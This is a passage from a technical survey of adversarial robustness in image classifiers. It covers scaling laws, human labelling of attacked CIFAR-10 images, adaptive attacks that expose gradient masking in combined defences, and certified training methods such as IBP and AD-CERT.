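where L_AT is the usual adversarial loss, h(x′) is the classifier's features on the attacked image, h_diffusion is the diffusion model's features, and g is a small network that translates between them. They report that this raised both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including when the classifier already trained on generated images. The diffusion features are not robust enough by themselves. A simple classifier built on them resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network did, but still needed adversarial training to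 be competitive.

### A scaling law for robustness

More images and larger networks both require more computation, and adversarial training already requires a lot. Bartoldson and colleagues measure computation in forward passes, each of which computes the network's output once. An ordinary training step is equivalent to about three, because it consists of one forward pass and a backward pass that takes twice as much work. With TRADES and ten steps of PGD, the attack takes 21 and the weight update another six, so each adversarial step takes 27, nine times as much as an ordinary one.

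To find out how best to spend this computation, they trained eight WideResNets with between 6 and 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images, with few repeats. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. Their generators had FIDs between 1.65 and 35.54. For perfect images, the law they fitted is

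L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and L is the TRADES loss on the test set under attack. For other images, the 9.89 is multiplied by (1 + FID)^−0.28 and the 0.48 by (1 + FID)^0.16.

Because the exponents are small, halving the N term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the D term takes about 20 times as many images. Adding weights or images can't reduce the constant at the end, and worse images raise it.

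For a network with 316 million weights trained on 100 million images from the best generator, which has an FID of 1.65, the law gives a loss of 0.061 + 0.109 + 0.561 = 0.731. Bartoldson and colleagues convert the loss L to robust accuracy with the linear formula 1.2575 − 0.7496L, which gives 71%. The table shows what the same constants imply for larger compute budgets. The accuracies are for a 40-step PGD attack and are about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack.

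| Network and data | Predicted loss | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 316 million weights, 100 million images, FID 1.65 | 0.731 | 71% |
| Ten times as many of both, FID 1.65 | 0.660 | 76% |
| Unlimited weights and images, FID 1.65 | 0.561 | 84% |
| Unlimited weights and images, FID 0 | 0.480 | 90% |

The model in the second row needs a hundred times as much computation as the one in the first and scores about five points higher. Better generators could therefore matter as much as larger networks, since they lower the minimum achievable error.

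The law made useful predictions within the range of existing experiments. It fitted results from two generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out when estimating its constants. It also implied that the 2023 record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data it trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights on more images, and it reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with the record holder's 70.69%. Network size and data should increase at about the same rate when the images are good, but more of the computation should go into the network when they are poor.

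Predictions far outside that range are much less certain. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people on this benchmark would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited perfect images, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Their largest training run used a little over 10²¹ operations. However, the published constants imply that 10³⁰ operations would give about 89% robust accuracy, and that no amount of computation would reach the 90.46% they estimate for people. The 10³⁰ estimate is therefore best read as the computation needed to get close to the highest accuracy those constants allow.

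The floor depends on the formula used to fit the results. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simpler curve, with no floor, to the lowest loss at each level of computation. For images with an FID of 1.76, that curve predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, while the main law predicts 0.61, with a floor of 0.56. These losses correspond to robust accuracies of about 88% and 80%. Both curves fit the experiments reasonably well, so we can't tell from them whether robustness levels off where the main law predicts. The experiments do suggest that each further point of robust accuracy will take a lot of computation with current methods.

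### People and the same altered images

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for independent evidence of a limit by testing people. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions of these images. The people got about 64% right on average, and did about 25% better on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would also have correctly labelled every image the network did, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%.

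Some of the altered images no longer looked like their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if two of the four labellers, or one with high confidence, gave the original label. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the alteration had made the image look like a different class, such as a horse that came to resemble a dog, and most of the labellers made the same mistake as the network.

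This weakens the benchmark's assumption that a change of 8/255 leaves the true label intact. It also qualifies Raghunathan and colleagues' argument that human vision proves an accurate and robust classifier is possible. On CIFAR-10's tiny images, the assumption seems to fail for about 7% of the test set when the attack targets a highly robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and colleagues in which alterations designed against robust networks fooled people more often than those designed against ordinary ones. As networks improve, images whose true label has changed may therefore make up a growing share of their remaining errors.

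The 90.46% figure does not measure how robust people are, because the attack targeted the network. The same calculation gives GPT-4 a score of 85.31%, well above the network's 73.71%, but the attack did not target GPT-4 either. The figure is also an upper estimate, because it assumes that people recognise the other 7,371 images, which nobody checked. The labellers were three members of the team that built the network, a small and unrepresentative sample.

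Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark, which would raise the network's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. But they looked for invalid images only among those the network got wrong, so removing them could only raise its score. A fair correction would apply the same test to every altered image. They also see the match between the human estimate and the law's 90% limit as support for both. The match is less precise than it looks, because another version of their law, which fits the lowest-quality images better, has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which corresponds to a limit of about 87%.

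### The gap to ordinary networks

*VanillaBench* measures how far robust models fall short of ordinary classifiers in clean accuracy, using 186 of RobustBench's models on four benchmarks. The table gives the average shortfall, in percentage points, against three references: the best published classifier for the dataset, an ordinary network of matched architecture, and the same match restricted to models whose exact architecture has a published result.

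| Benchmark | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to matched | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10 models) |
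| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30 models) |

The matched gap is the most informative of the three because the best published classifiers often use stronger architectures than the robust models do. It is largest on CIFAR-100, where even the top RobustBench entry, which MixedNUTS uses as its robust network, correctly labels only about three-quarters of unaltered images.

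*VanillaBench* found a reference for 184 models, but 94 of these references are proxies, meaning a related architecture that stands in for one with no published ordinary result. For example, it compares WideResNet-70-16 with an ordinary WideResNet-40-8, which has 95.34% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The much smaller WideResNet-28-10 has an exact match at 96.0%. The larger robust network is therefore compared with a less accurate reference, which makes its gap look smaller. Using only exact matches changes the CIFAR-10 gap by just 0.3 points but shrinks the CIFAR-100 gap by 3.5. It also changes which models are in the average, so the difference is not purely an effect of the proxies.

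The exact matches are also uncertain. RobustBench lists an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% clean accuracy, 1.2 points below the figure *VanillaBench* uses for the same architecture. For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* uses ordinary networks trained with an older recipe, and replacing them with the stronger versions available from an improved recipe would widen the gap.

An average over the whole leaderboard also includes old and failed defences. Four of the CIFAR-10 models have less than 2% robust accuracy, so their clean accuracy doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses by becoming robust. The ten most robust models on that benchmark average 93.65% clean accuracy, six points more than the full set. On ImageNet, the average for new entries rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. Across entries, clean and robust accuracy tend to rise together, which might suggest that the conflict between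 them is disappearing.

Leaderboards don't isolate the effect of adversarial training on accuracy, because later entries also have more data and larger networks, which can raise clean and robust accuracy at once. *VanillaBench* compares robust networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture, but it doesn't match their training data. The top CIFAR-10 network trained on hundreds of millions of generated images, while the published ordinary networks mostly trained on the original 50,000, so the leaderboard doesn't show how accurate an ordinary network would be with the same images. Some entries also contain an ordinary network. The CIFAR-10 model closest to its matched reference in clean accuracy, 0.11 points below it, is the adaptive smoothing mixture, whose more accurate half had no adversarial training.

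The size of the gap also depends on the budget, which is set by convention. The gap on CIFAR-10 is less than half as large for the Euclidean budget of 0.5 as for the max-norm budget of 8/255. But changing every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean budget, so the smaller gap does not mean that Euclidean robustness inherently sacrifices less accuracy. Hou and Liu's networks lost less clean accuracy when they trained with smaller max-norm budgets, and a larger Euclidean budget would presumably widen the Euclidean gap. The ImageNet figure uses half the max-norm budget of the CIFAR figures, so the gaps of 8.52 points on ImageNet and 7.59 on CIFAR-10 correspond to different amounts of protection.

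## Adaptive attacks on combined defences

Adding a component to an adversarially trained network can raise its measured robustness by moving the decision boundary away from the images, or only by making the nearby boundary harder for an attack to find. AutoAttack, which relies mainly on gradients, often doesn't distinguish between the two. Researchers have therefore designed separate attacks for many combined defences, and most of the claimed gains have disappeared under these attacks.

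### How a component can hide the boundary

The linear model with w = (2, −1) gave the input (0.5, 0.2) a score of 0.8 and a max-norm margin of 0.267. If a defender rounds each coordinate to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score, the score is still 0.8, but it no longer changes when a coordinate moves slightly. The gradient is zero, so PGD stays at its starting point, which is almost never misclassified. The example therefore looks safe at a budget of 0.26.

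But an attacker can move the input to (0.24, 0.46), which rounds to (0.2, 0.5) and scores −0.1. Without rounding, the same point scores 0.02 and keeps its correct label. Rounding reduces the margin from 0.267 to 0.25 while making the model look more robust.

An adaptive attack avoids this problem by computing gradients with a substitute for the component that causes it. Here, the attack would ignore the rounding when choosing a direction, then test each altered input on the real system. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the component is random, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Other defences require a different loss, as the dummy classes did.

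### Combinations of weak defences

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. Its attacks, which used full knowledge of how each combination worked, broke all three combinations tested.

The first, feature squeezing, classifies three versions of an image: the original, one with fewer colour levels and one smoothed with a median filter. It rejects the image if the predictions differ too much. Its designers chose the two operations to cover different attacks, since reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. The second uses one classifier for all the classes and specialist classifiers for subsets of them, and treats disagreement as a sign of attack. The third, which He and colleagues built themselves, combines three published detectors and rejects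 an image if any of them flags it.

They measured the average Euclidean change needed to fool each system, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Dataset | Change needed without defence | Change needed with the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 |
| Generalist and specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

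The combinations forced attackers to make larger changes, but He and colleagues judged these still small, and imperceptible on CIFAR-10. In feature squeezing on MNIST, most of the increase came from colour reduction, which alone required a change of 3.86, compared with 1.57 for smoothing alone and 4.76 for the full detector.

On CIFAR-10, fooling colour reduction alone seemed to require a larger change (0.945) than fooling the full detector. This is unlikely to reflect the true margins, because an image that passes the full detector must get nearly the same prediction after colour reduction, and so usually fools that component too. The attack on colour reduction alone was probably weaker, because colour reduction removes the gradient and the attack relied on coming across a damaging image by chance.

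He and colleagues suggest that the three detectors added little to one another because images that fooled one often fooled the others. Their measurements support this only in part. Images designed to fool either of the first two detectors also fooled the third more than 90% of the time, so the third added little to them. But images designed to fool the third fooled the others only about a fifth of the time. An attacker doesn't need this overlap, however, because they can search directly for an image that fools all three.

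These tests used at most 100 images from each dataset, and none of the combinations contained an adversarially trained classifier. They are good evidence that weak defences do not reliably reinforce one another, but they do not show whether a weak defence can strengthen a network that is already robust.

### Adding components to adversarial training

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, including several combinations of this kind. Its attacks circumvented all thirteen, although nearly all the defences' designers had already tried adaptive attacks.

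A combined defence can look strong even when nothing blocks the gradient. For example, Pang and colleagues (2019) trained an ensemble of networks for diversity, using a loss that rewarded the members for distributing probability over the wrong classes in different ways. They hoped that no single alteration would fool every member. The ensemble reportedly had 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a max-norm budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255.

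Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the original attacks, which took only ten steps, had stopped too early. Larger steps lowered accuracy to 26%, and running the attack to convergence lowered it to 10%. Repeated starts and a second type of attack brought it to 0%. The diversity reward made the members' predictions differ, but it did not directly push any member's boundary away from the data. The accuracy of two other ensemble defences also fell below 5%.

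The table shows four defences that used adversarial training together with another component, all on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

| Added component | Adversarial training alone | Combination, as claimed | Combination, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | over 40% | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net | over 40% | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference | 42.5% | about 57% | 43.9% |
| One detector per class | higher than 37% | 55% | 37% |

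Tramèr and colleagues give the "over 40%" figure for a ResNet-18, the architecture in both of those tests. The system in the last row could reject inputs, and it wrongly rejected 5% of unaltered images.

k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, so the scores jump and their gradients say little about larger changes. Averaging the gradient over many nearby images restored a useful direction and left the network with almost no robustness.

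Three of the four combinations ended up less robust than adversarial training alone. This can happen when the added component blocks the inner attack that adversarial training relies on, so the network trains on weak adversarial examples and never learns to resist strong ones. The one-step training that Mądry and colleagues tried fails in a similar way, but there the attack is weak because it takes only one step.

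ME-Net uses input purification, which tries to remove an alteration before the classifier processes the image. It deletes random pixels and estimates the missing values from the rest. Its adversarial training used PGD with BPDA, but did not average over the random deletions. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 40 draws of the deletions at each step of their attack, robust accuracy fell from 50% to 32%.

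Tramèr and colleagues removed the purification step from a version of ME-Net that had not been adversarially trained and attacked the classifier directly, but could not push its accuracy below 10%. Training on incomplete images had apparently made the network slightly robust. The adversarially trained version did not gain this benefit and still did worse than ordinary adversarial training. Purifiers can also be neural networks, but Stalder and colleagues note that these are themselves vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

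Mixup inference did the least harm. It blends the input with other images and averages the network's scores over the blends. Accuracy was 63.4% under an attack that ignored the blending and about 57% under the designers' own adaptive attack. Under an attack that accounted for the blending at every step, accuracy was only 1.4 points above the base network's. Tramèr and colleagues expected repeated attacks to lower it further, so the 1.4-point difference is weak evidence of a gain.

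They do not claim that these ideas are worthless. Some versions might improve robustness, but the original tests could not show it.

### Three cases on RobustBench

RobustBench allows a closer comparison because it lists both the combined defence and the adversarially trained network inside it. In three CIFAR-10 cases, the component added to the network raised accuracy under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the defence reversed the gain.

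| Added component | Base network | Base alone | With component, AutoAttack | With component, fitted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural-ODE block | WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) modifies a trained network without retraining it. For each channel of internal features, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training set. It then replaces every feature value within ασ of μ with μ and leaves the other values unchanged. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little useful information, but an attacker can exploit them.

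Suppose μ is 1 and ασ is 0.1. Values of 0.95 and 1.08 both become 1, so an attack that moves a feature between them has no effect. But at 1.1 the output jumps from 1 to 1.1, so a tiny push across that point has a larger effect than it would without MeanSparse. MeanSparse can therefore suppress or amplify a change, depending on where the feature starts.

Inside the band the slope is zero, so no gradient passes through. Amini and colleagues note that this hinders training, since most feature values lie near the mean, so they add the operator only after training. The zero slope also hinders gradient-based attacks. They choose α by searching for the value that gives the highest robustness without losing clean accuracy. If they measure robustness in that search with a gradient-based attack, they may select a value that blocks the attack rather than one that enlarges margins.

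RobustBench obtained the lower figures for both MeanSparse networks with versions of PGD that used BPDA. Amini and colleagues also reported gains of 2.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.6 points on ImageNet. These gains were also measured with AutoAttack, so they need the same check.

The neural-ODE block comes from *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang and Ding, 2021). An ordinary differential equation (ODE) describes how a quantity changes over time. The block starts an ODE from the network's features and lets them evolve towards a stable equilibrium. If the original and attacked images start close enough together, they should settle at the same equilibrium and receive the same label. Kang and Ding say the block is compatible with many other defences.

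A one-dimensional equation shows how such a block could hide a boundary without moving it. A feature z evolves according to dz/dt = z − z³, and its final sign determines the label. Every positive starting value moves towards 1 and every negative one towards −1. A feature that starts at 0.3 reaches 0.9998 by time 5, and a small change in its starting value changes the result by only 0.0017 times as much. The gradient has almost vanished, but the boundary is still at zero. If an attack on the base network moves the feature from 0.3 to −0.05, the block then moves it to −0.99 and the label is wrong.

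The fitted attack in this case was simple. It ran AutoAttack and also tested the combination on images altered to fool the base network without the block. Accuracy fell by seven points. The result fits the one-dimensional example, although it does not show that Kang and Ding's block fails for exactly this reason.

RobustBench lists two WideResNet-70-16 models from the same 2021 paper, with robust accuracies of 66.56% and 64.20%. The label on the neural-ODE entry identifies its base network as the 66.56% version, which was trained on outside images. Anyone who used the other version by mistake would conclude that the block had made no difference.

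None of the three cases shows a gain in worst-case robustness. The apparent gains existed only under an attack that did not suit the added component. Each percentage is an upper bound, so the first combination's true robust accuracy on the test set is at most 73.10%. The base network's true robust accuracy may also be lower than its listed 73.71%, so it doesn't follow from these figures that MeanSparse did harm. But the best available estimate for each combination is lower than the estimate for its base, by 0.6, 2.1 and 2.4 points.

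Adaptive attacks do not always have such a large effect. The robust accuracy of MixedNUTS, a mixed classifier that trades some robustness for clean accuracy, dropped only from 70.08% to 69.71%.

### Noise and filters

The noise-and-filter preprocessing of Stalder and colleagues provides the best recent evidence that an added component helps. They argue that noise and filtering protect against different kinds of adversarial example. Adding noise should help when the misclassified inputs near an image form thin strands, because a random shift will usually move the attacked image out of the strand. An ideal filter pulls an altered image back towards the original, so it should help unless misclassified inputs lie very close to the original. To defeat both, an attack would need a thick region of misclassified inputs very close to the original.

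Their theory assumes a filter that leaves unaltered images unchanged, which they admit no real filter does. The idea of thin strands also fits poorly with measurements by Paiton and colleagues. In the CIFAR-10 networks they tested, the boundary was usually about as close between the directions their search found as along those directions.

The experiments are more convincing. Stalder and colleagues tested noise and filtering, separately and together, on a small network with ordinary training. Under an attack that averages over the noise, robust accuracy was 0.2% with neither, 1.2% with filtering, 12.0% with noise and 18.9% with both. The combined gain was 18.7 points, while the separate gains add up to 12.8. The combined gain exceeded the sum under four of the five attacks they tried.

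A more-than-additive gain in accuracy does not by itself show that the methods work in different ways. Suppose an image has a margin of 2/255, noise adds 4/255 and filtering adds 3/255. Against a budget of 8/255, neither method is enough alone, but together they raise the margin to 9/255 and the image counts as robust. The gains in margin are additive, but accuracy changes only when the total margin passes the budget. On Imagenet10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the more-than-additive effect disappeared, and noise alone did about as well as the combination.

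The next table shows the results of adding the preprocessing to adversarially trained networks. "EOT" means the version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over the noise.

| Network | Without preprocessing | With, AutoAttack | With, EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, 1 million generated images | 61.60% | 69.60% | 67.2% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 20 million | 64.40% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WideResNet-82-12, 50 million | 71.41% (with 150 million) | 74.32% | 73.00% |

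The claimed lead of 0.6 points over the previous best comes from the last row, where the network scores 74.32%, compared with 73.71% for the best network without added components. But that comparison uses the attack that ignores randomness. Under the more suitable attack, the network scores 73.00%, 0.7 points below the previous best. Its clean accuracy is also lower, at 90.12% compared with 93.68%.

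Even under EOT, every network in the table did better with the preprocessing than without it. The largest gained 1.6 points with a third as many generated images. The smaller networks show larger gains, but part of these may come from weak baselines. Stalder and colleagues' baseline WideResNet-28-10, trained on 20 million generated images, reached 64.40%, while RobustBench lists 67.31% for a network with the same architecture and number of generated images. Against that figure, the gain is 3.6 points instead of 6.5. Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that their baselines fell somewhat short of published results, which they could not explain.

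Some of the gain may not be real, because an attack that averaged over more random draws of the noise could lower the reported accuracy. Stalder and colleagues do not state how many draws their EOT version of AutoAttack averaged at each step. A separate PGD attack used only two, compared with the 40 that Tramèr and colleagues used against ME-Net. Averaging n independent draws reduces the random error in the gradient by a factor of √n, which is about 1.4 for two draws and 6.3 for 40.

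They also designed an attack that leaves out the noise and uses only the filtered image, reasoning that the noise averages to zero. This takes less computation but is only an approximation. Because the filter is not linear, filtering many noisy copies and averaging the results may not give the same image as filtering the original once. The attack also took at most ten steps, the same number that proved too few for the diverse ensemble.

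Stalder and colleagues report that the preprocessing still helped under this attack, by at least 5.5 points at the standard budget. They concede that some of the gain at larger budgets probably comes from gradient masking by the filter. Their results make a real improvement plausible, but other researchers would need to attack the same networks with many more draws and steps to measure it.

### Checks for a claim of complementarity

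The designers would have found most of these failures before publication if they had run a few more tests. Anyone who claims that a component complements adversarial training should run the following checks.

1. Compare the combination with each method alone under the same training conditions, using clean accuracy and the lowest known robust accuracy instead of only the AutoAttack score.
2. Try the altered images that fooled the base network on the combination. This takes almost no extra computation, and a similar test removed the neural-ODE block's entire gain.
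3. Attack through the added component. Use a smooth substitute wherever its gradient vanishes, and average over any randomness. Increase the number of draws, steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling.
4. Make sure that the attack's loss rewards an error by the whole system, as DAWA's does for networks with dummy classes.
5. Increase the budget until accuracy falls to chance. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a max-norm budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can label more than 10% of a balanced ten-class test set correctly. One of the ensembles that Tramèr and colleagues broke had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at that budget, which meant that the attack was failing.
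6. If the component is present during adversarial training, adapt the training attack to it as well. Otherwise the combination may be less robust than the base network, as ME-Net was.
7. Release the code and trained weights so that other researchers can design their own attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack worked against all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

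A combination that passes all these checks could still fail against a better attack, since only a mathematical proof can rule that out.

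## Proofs of robustness and combined certified training

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof, for one image, that no allowed alteration changes the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier finds a certificate. It is a lower bound, because a verifier can fail to find a proof for an image that is in fact robust:

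certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The training methods differ in the same way. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) explains that adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, since PGD may miss the worst alteration, while certified training usually minimises an upper bound. Combining the two has produced some of the best certified networks. Gains in certified accuracy cannot come from gradient masking, because a certificate does not depend on an attack failing.

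### Interval bounds on a small network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to compute a certificate. It starts with an interval that contains each input and computes, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each unit's output. If a layer computes Wx + b and its inputs lie within r of a centre c, its outputs lie within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| is W with its entries' minus signs removed. For a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, IBP applies the function to both ends of the interval.

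An example network has two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), and the score 2h₁ − 3h₂. When both units are active, the score is 2x₁ − x₂, as in the linear example, so it is again 0.8 at x = (0.5, 0.2). For a max-norm budget of 0.1, IBP proceeds as follows.

1. x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3.
2. h₁ therefore lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and h₂ between 0.1 and 0.3.
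3. The lowest possible score combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which gives 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.1.

The result is positive, so the label cannot change. But the true worst score is 0.5. The IBP bound is lower because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₂ = 0.1, with the highest h₂, which requires x₂ = 0.3, and no single input satisfies both. As a function of ε, the IBP bound is 0.8 − 7ε, while the true worst score is 0.8 − 3ε. IBP can therefore certify this input only up to ε = 0.114, although its margin is 0.267.

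Stronger verifiers keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. At ε = 0.2, IBP gives a lowest score of −0.6, which does not prove robustness. But both units are active throughout the allowed set, so the network is linear there and a stronger verifier finds the exact value, 0.2. If a unit could be either on or off, a complete verifier bounds the two cases separately, a method called branch and bound. It always reaches an answer, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. IBP takes only about as much computation as two evaluations of the network (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, 2023), so it is fast enough to use in every training step.

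### Training on the bounds alone

IBP training computes the loss from the worst scores that the intervals allow. In the example at ε = 0.2, this loss is 1.037, while the true worst-case loss is 0.598. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that the bounds can be weak for general networks, but that with suitable training the network adapts to make them tight. The small network could do this with h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂) and the score 2h₁ − h₂, which would keep the score at this input the same and reduce the factor from 7 to 3.

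A deep network usually cannot remove the looseness so neatly. The factor 7 is the sum of the absolute weights along every path from input to output, including paths that cancel each other and so give an attacker nothing to exploit. Training on the bound penalises all these paths, and the looseness grows with each layer. The network then has to give up useful features as well as fragile ones, which is why researchers call IBP training over-regularised. *TAPS* (2023) combines IBP with adversarial training. It improves on IBP's clean and certified accuracy, and attributes this to avoiding over-regularisation.

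Training on tighter bounds has consistently given worse results than training on the looser bounds of IBP. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite Jovanović and colleagues, who argue that this happens because tighter bounds make the loss less continuous and harder to minimise.

### Mixing the attack and the bound

De Palma and colleagues studied losses that move continuously from the adversarial loss to the IBP loss as a mixing weight α goes from 0 to 1. The simplest, MTL-IBP, is a weighted average:

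(1 − α) · L(x′) + α · L_IBP(x)

where L(x′) is the loss on the attacked image. Their CC-IBP averages the scores instead of the losses. SABR, an earlier method by Müller and colleagues, computes IBP bounds over a smaller box of half-width αε, placed as close to the attacked image as the allowed set permits.

In the example with ε = 0.2 and α = ½, the attack finds (0.3, 0.4), where the score is 0.2, and the IBP bound is −0.6. CC-IBP averages them to −0.2. SABR uses a box of half-width 0.1 around (0.4, 0.3), and its lowest IBP score is also −0.2. CC-IBP and SABR therefore have the same loss, 0.798, while MTL-IBP has a loss of 0.818. All three losses lie between the adversarial loss of 0.598 and the IBP loss of 1.037. A mixed loss can fall below the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. The certificates come from running a verifier on the trained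 network.

The table compares methods on CIFAR-10. The figures for PGD come from *CTBENCH* (2024), which retrained many methods in one codebase, and the rest come from the comparison by Melis and colleagues. All networks except SortNet use ReLU.

| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD alone | 88.67% | about 0% | 78.71% | about 0% |
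| IBP alone | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

"About 0%" means that the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. With a sample of ten, the true share it could certify in that time could be as high as about a quarter. Uncertified images are not necessarily vulnerable, since the PGD network kept 72.41% accuracy under attack at 2/255.

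At a perturbation budget of 2/255, MTL-IBP, which adds an adversarial attack loss to IBP training, gains 11 points of clean accuracy and 8 points of certified accuracy over IBP alone, so the two objectives are complementary at this budget. At 8/255, it gains almost 6 points of clean accuracy but only 0.1 points of certified accuracy.

The best mixing weight, α, also depends on the perturbation budget. De Palma and colleagues found that MTL-IBP worked best with α between 0.001 and 0.01 at 2/255, and around 0.5 at 8/255. At the smaller budget, branch and bound can certify many images that IBP cannot, so a little IBP training is enough. At the larger budget, branch and bound is less effective, so training has to make the network easier to verify. As α increases, clean accuracy falls steadily, while certified accuracy can rise and then fall.

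De Palma and colleagues compared the losses for different values of α with a branch-and-bound estimate of the true worst-case loss. The loss that gave the best compromise overestimated this reference at 2/255 and underestimated it at 8/255, so the best α was not the one whose loss came closest to the worst case.

Training details matter as much as the loss formula. Fan and Li had used the MTL-IBP loss with α = 0.5 at 8/255, and IBP certified 26.22% of images for their network. De Palma and colleagues later reached 34.61% with the same α and the same verifier. They attribute the improvement partly to better initialisation and regularisation. They also tuned their settings on the test images, as is common in this field, so their main results are probably somewhat optimistic. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) retrained four methods with their published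 settings to check that its gains did not come from a change of codebase.

### Distillation and Lipschitz networks

AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, replaces the adversarial part of the loss with guidance from an adversarially trained teacher:

(1 − α) · KL(teacher(x) ‖ student(x′)) + α · L_IBP(x)

The student learns to give an attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the original. This is equivalent to adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. The teacher therefore contributes to the student's provable robustness, even though the verifier can certify almost nothing about the teacher.

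AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues report for ReLU networks, but its lead is small. CC-DIST, an earlier method that also uses a teacher, reached 64.60% at 2/255 and 35.52% at 8/255, and its clean accuracy was 2.3 and 1.4 points higher than AD-CERT's. In a separate comparison in the same paper, AD-CERT scored 65.20% and 35.60%, so its two results at 8/255 differ by almost as much as its lead.

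SortNet, from 2022, still has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in this comparison. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most Ld. SortNet's architecture guarantees that it is 1-Lipschitz in the max norm, so an attack of size ε can lower the top score by at most ε and raise another by at most ε. A lead of more than 2ε therefore certifies the prediction without a search. The restriction seems to do more harm at 2/255, where SortNet is 8 points behind AD-CERT. Lipschitz networks have since become much larger. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) cites LipNeXt, a 2026 design for models with a billion parameters.

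### The price of a proof

Melis and colleagues tested AD-CERT students and their teachers with both AutoAttack and a verifier. Teacher and student have the same seven-layer architecture, so the comparison shows how making a network verifiable affects its accuracy.

| Budget and network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 2/255, student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
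| 8/255, teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| 8/255, student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

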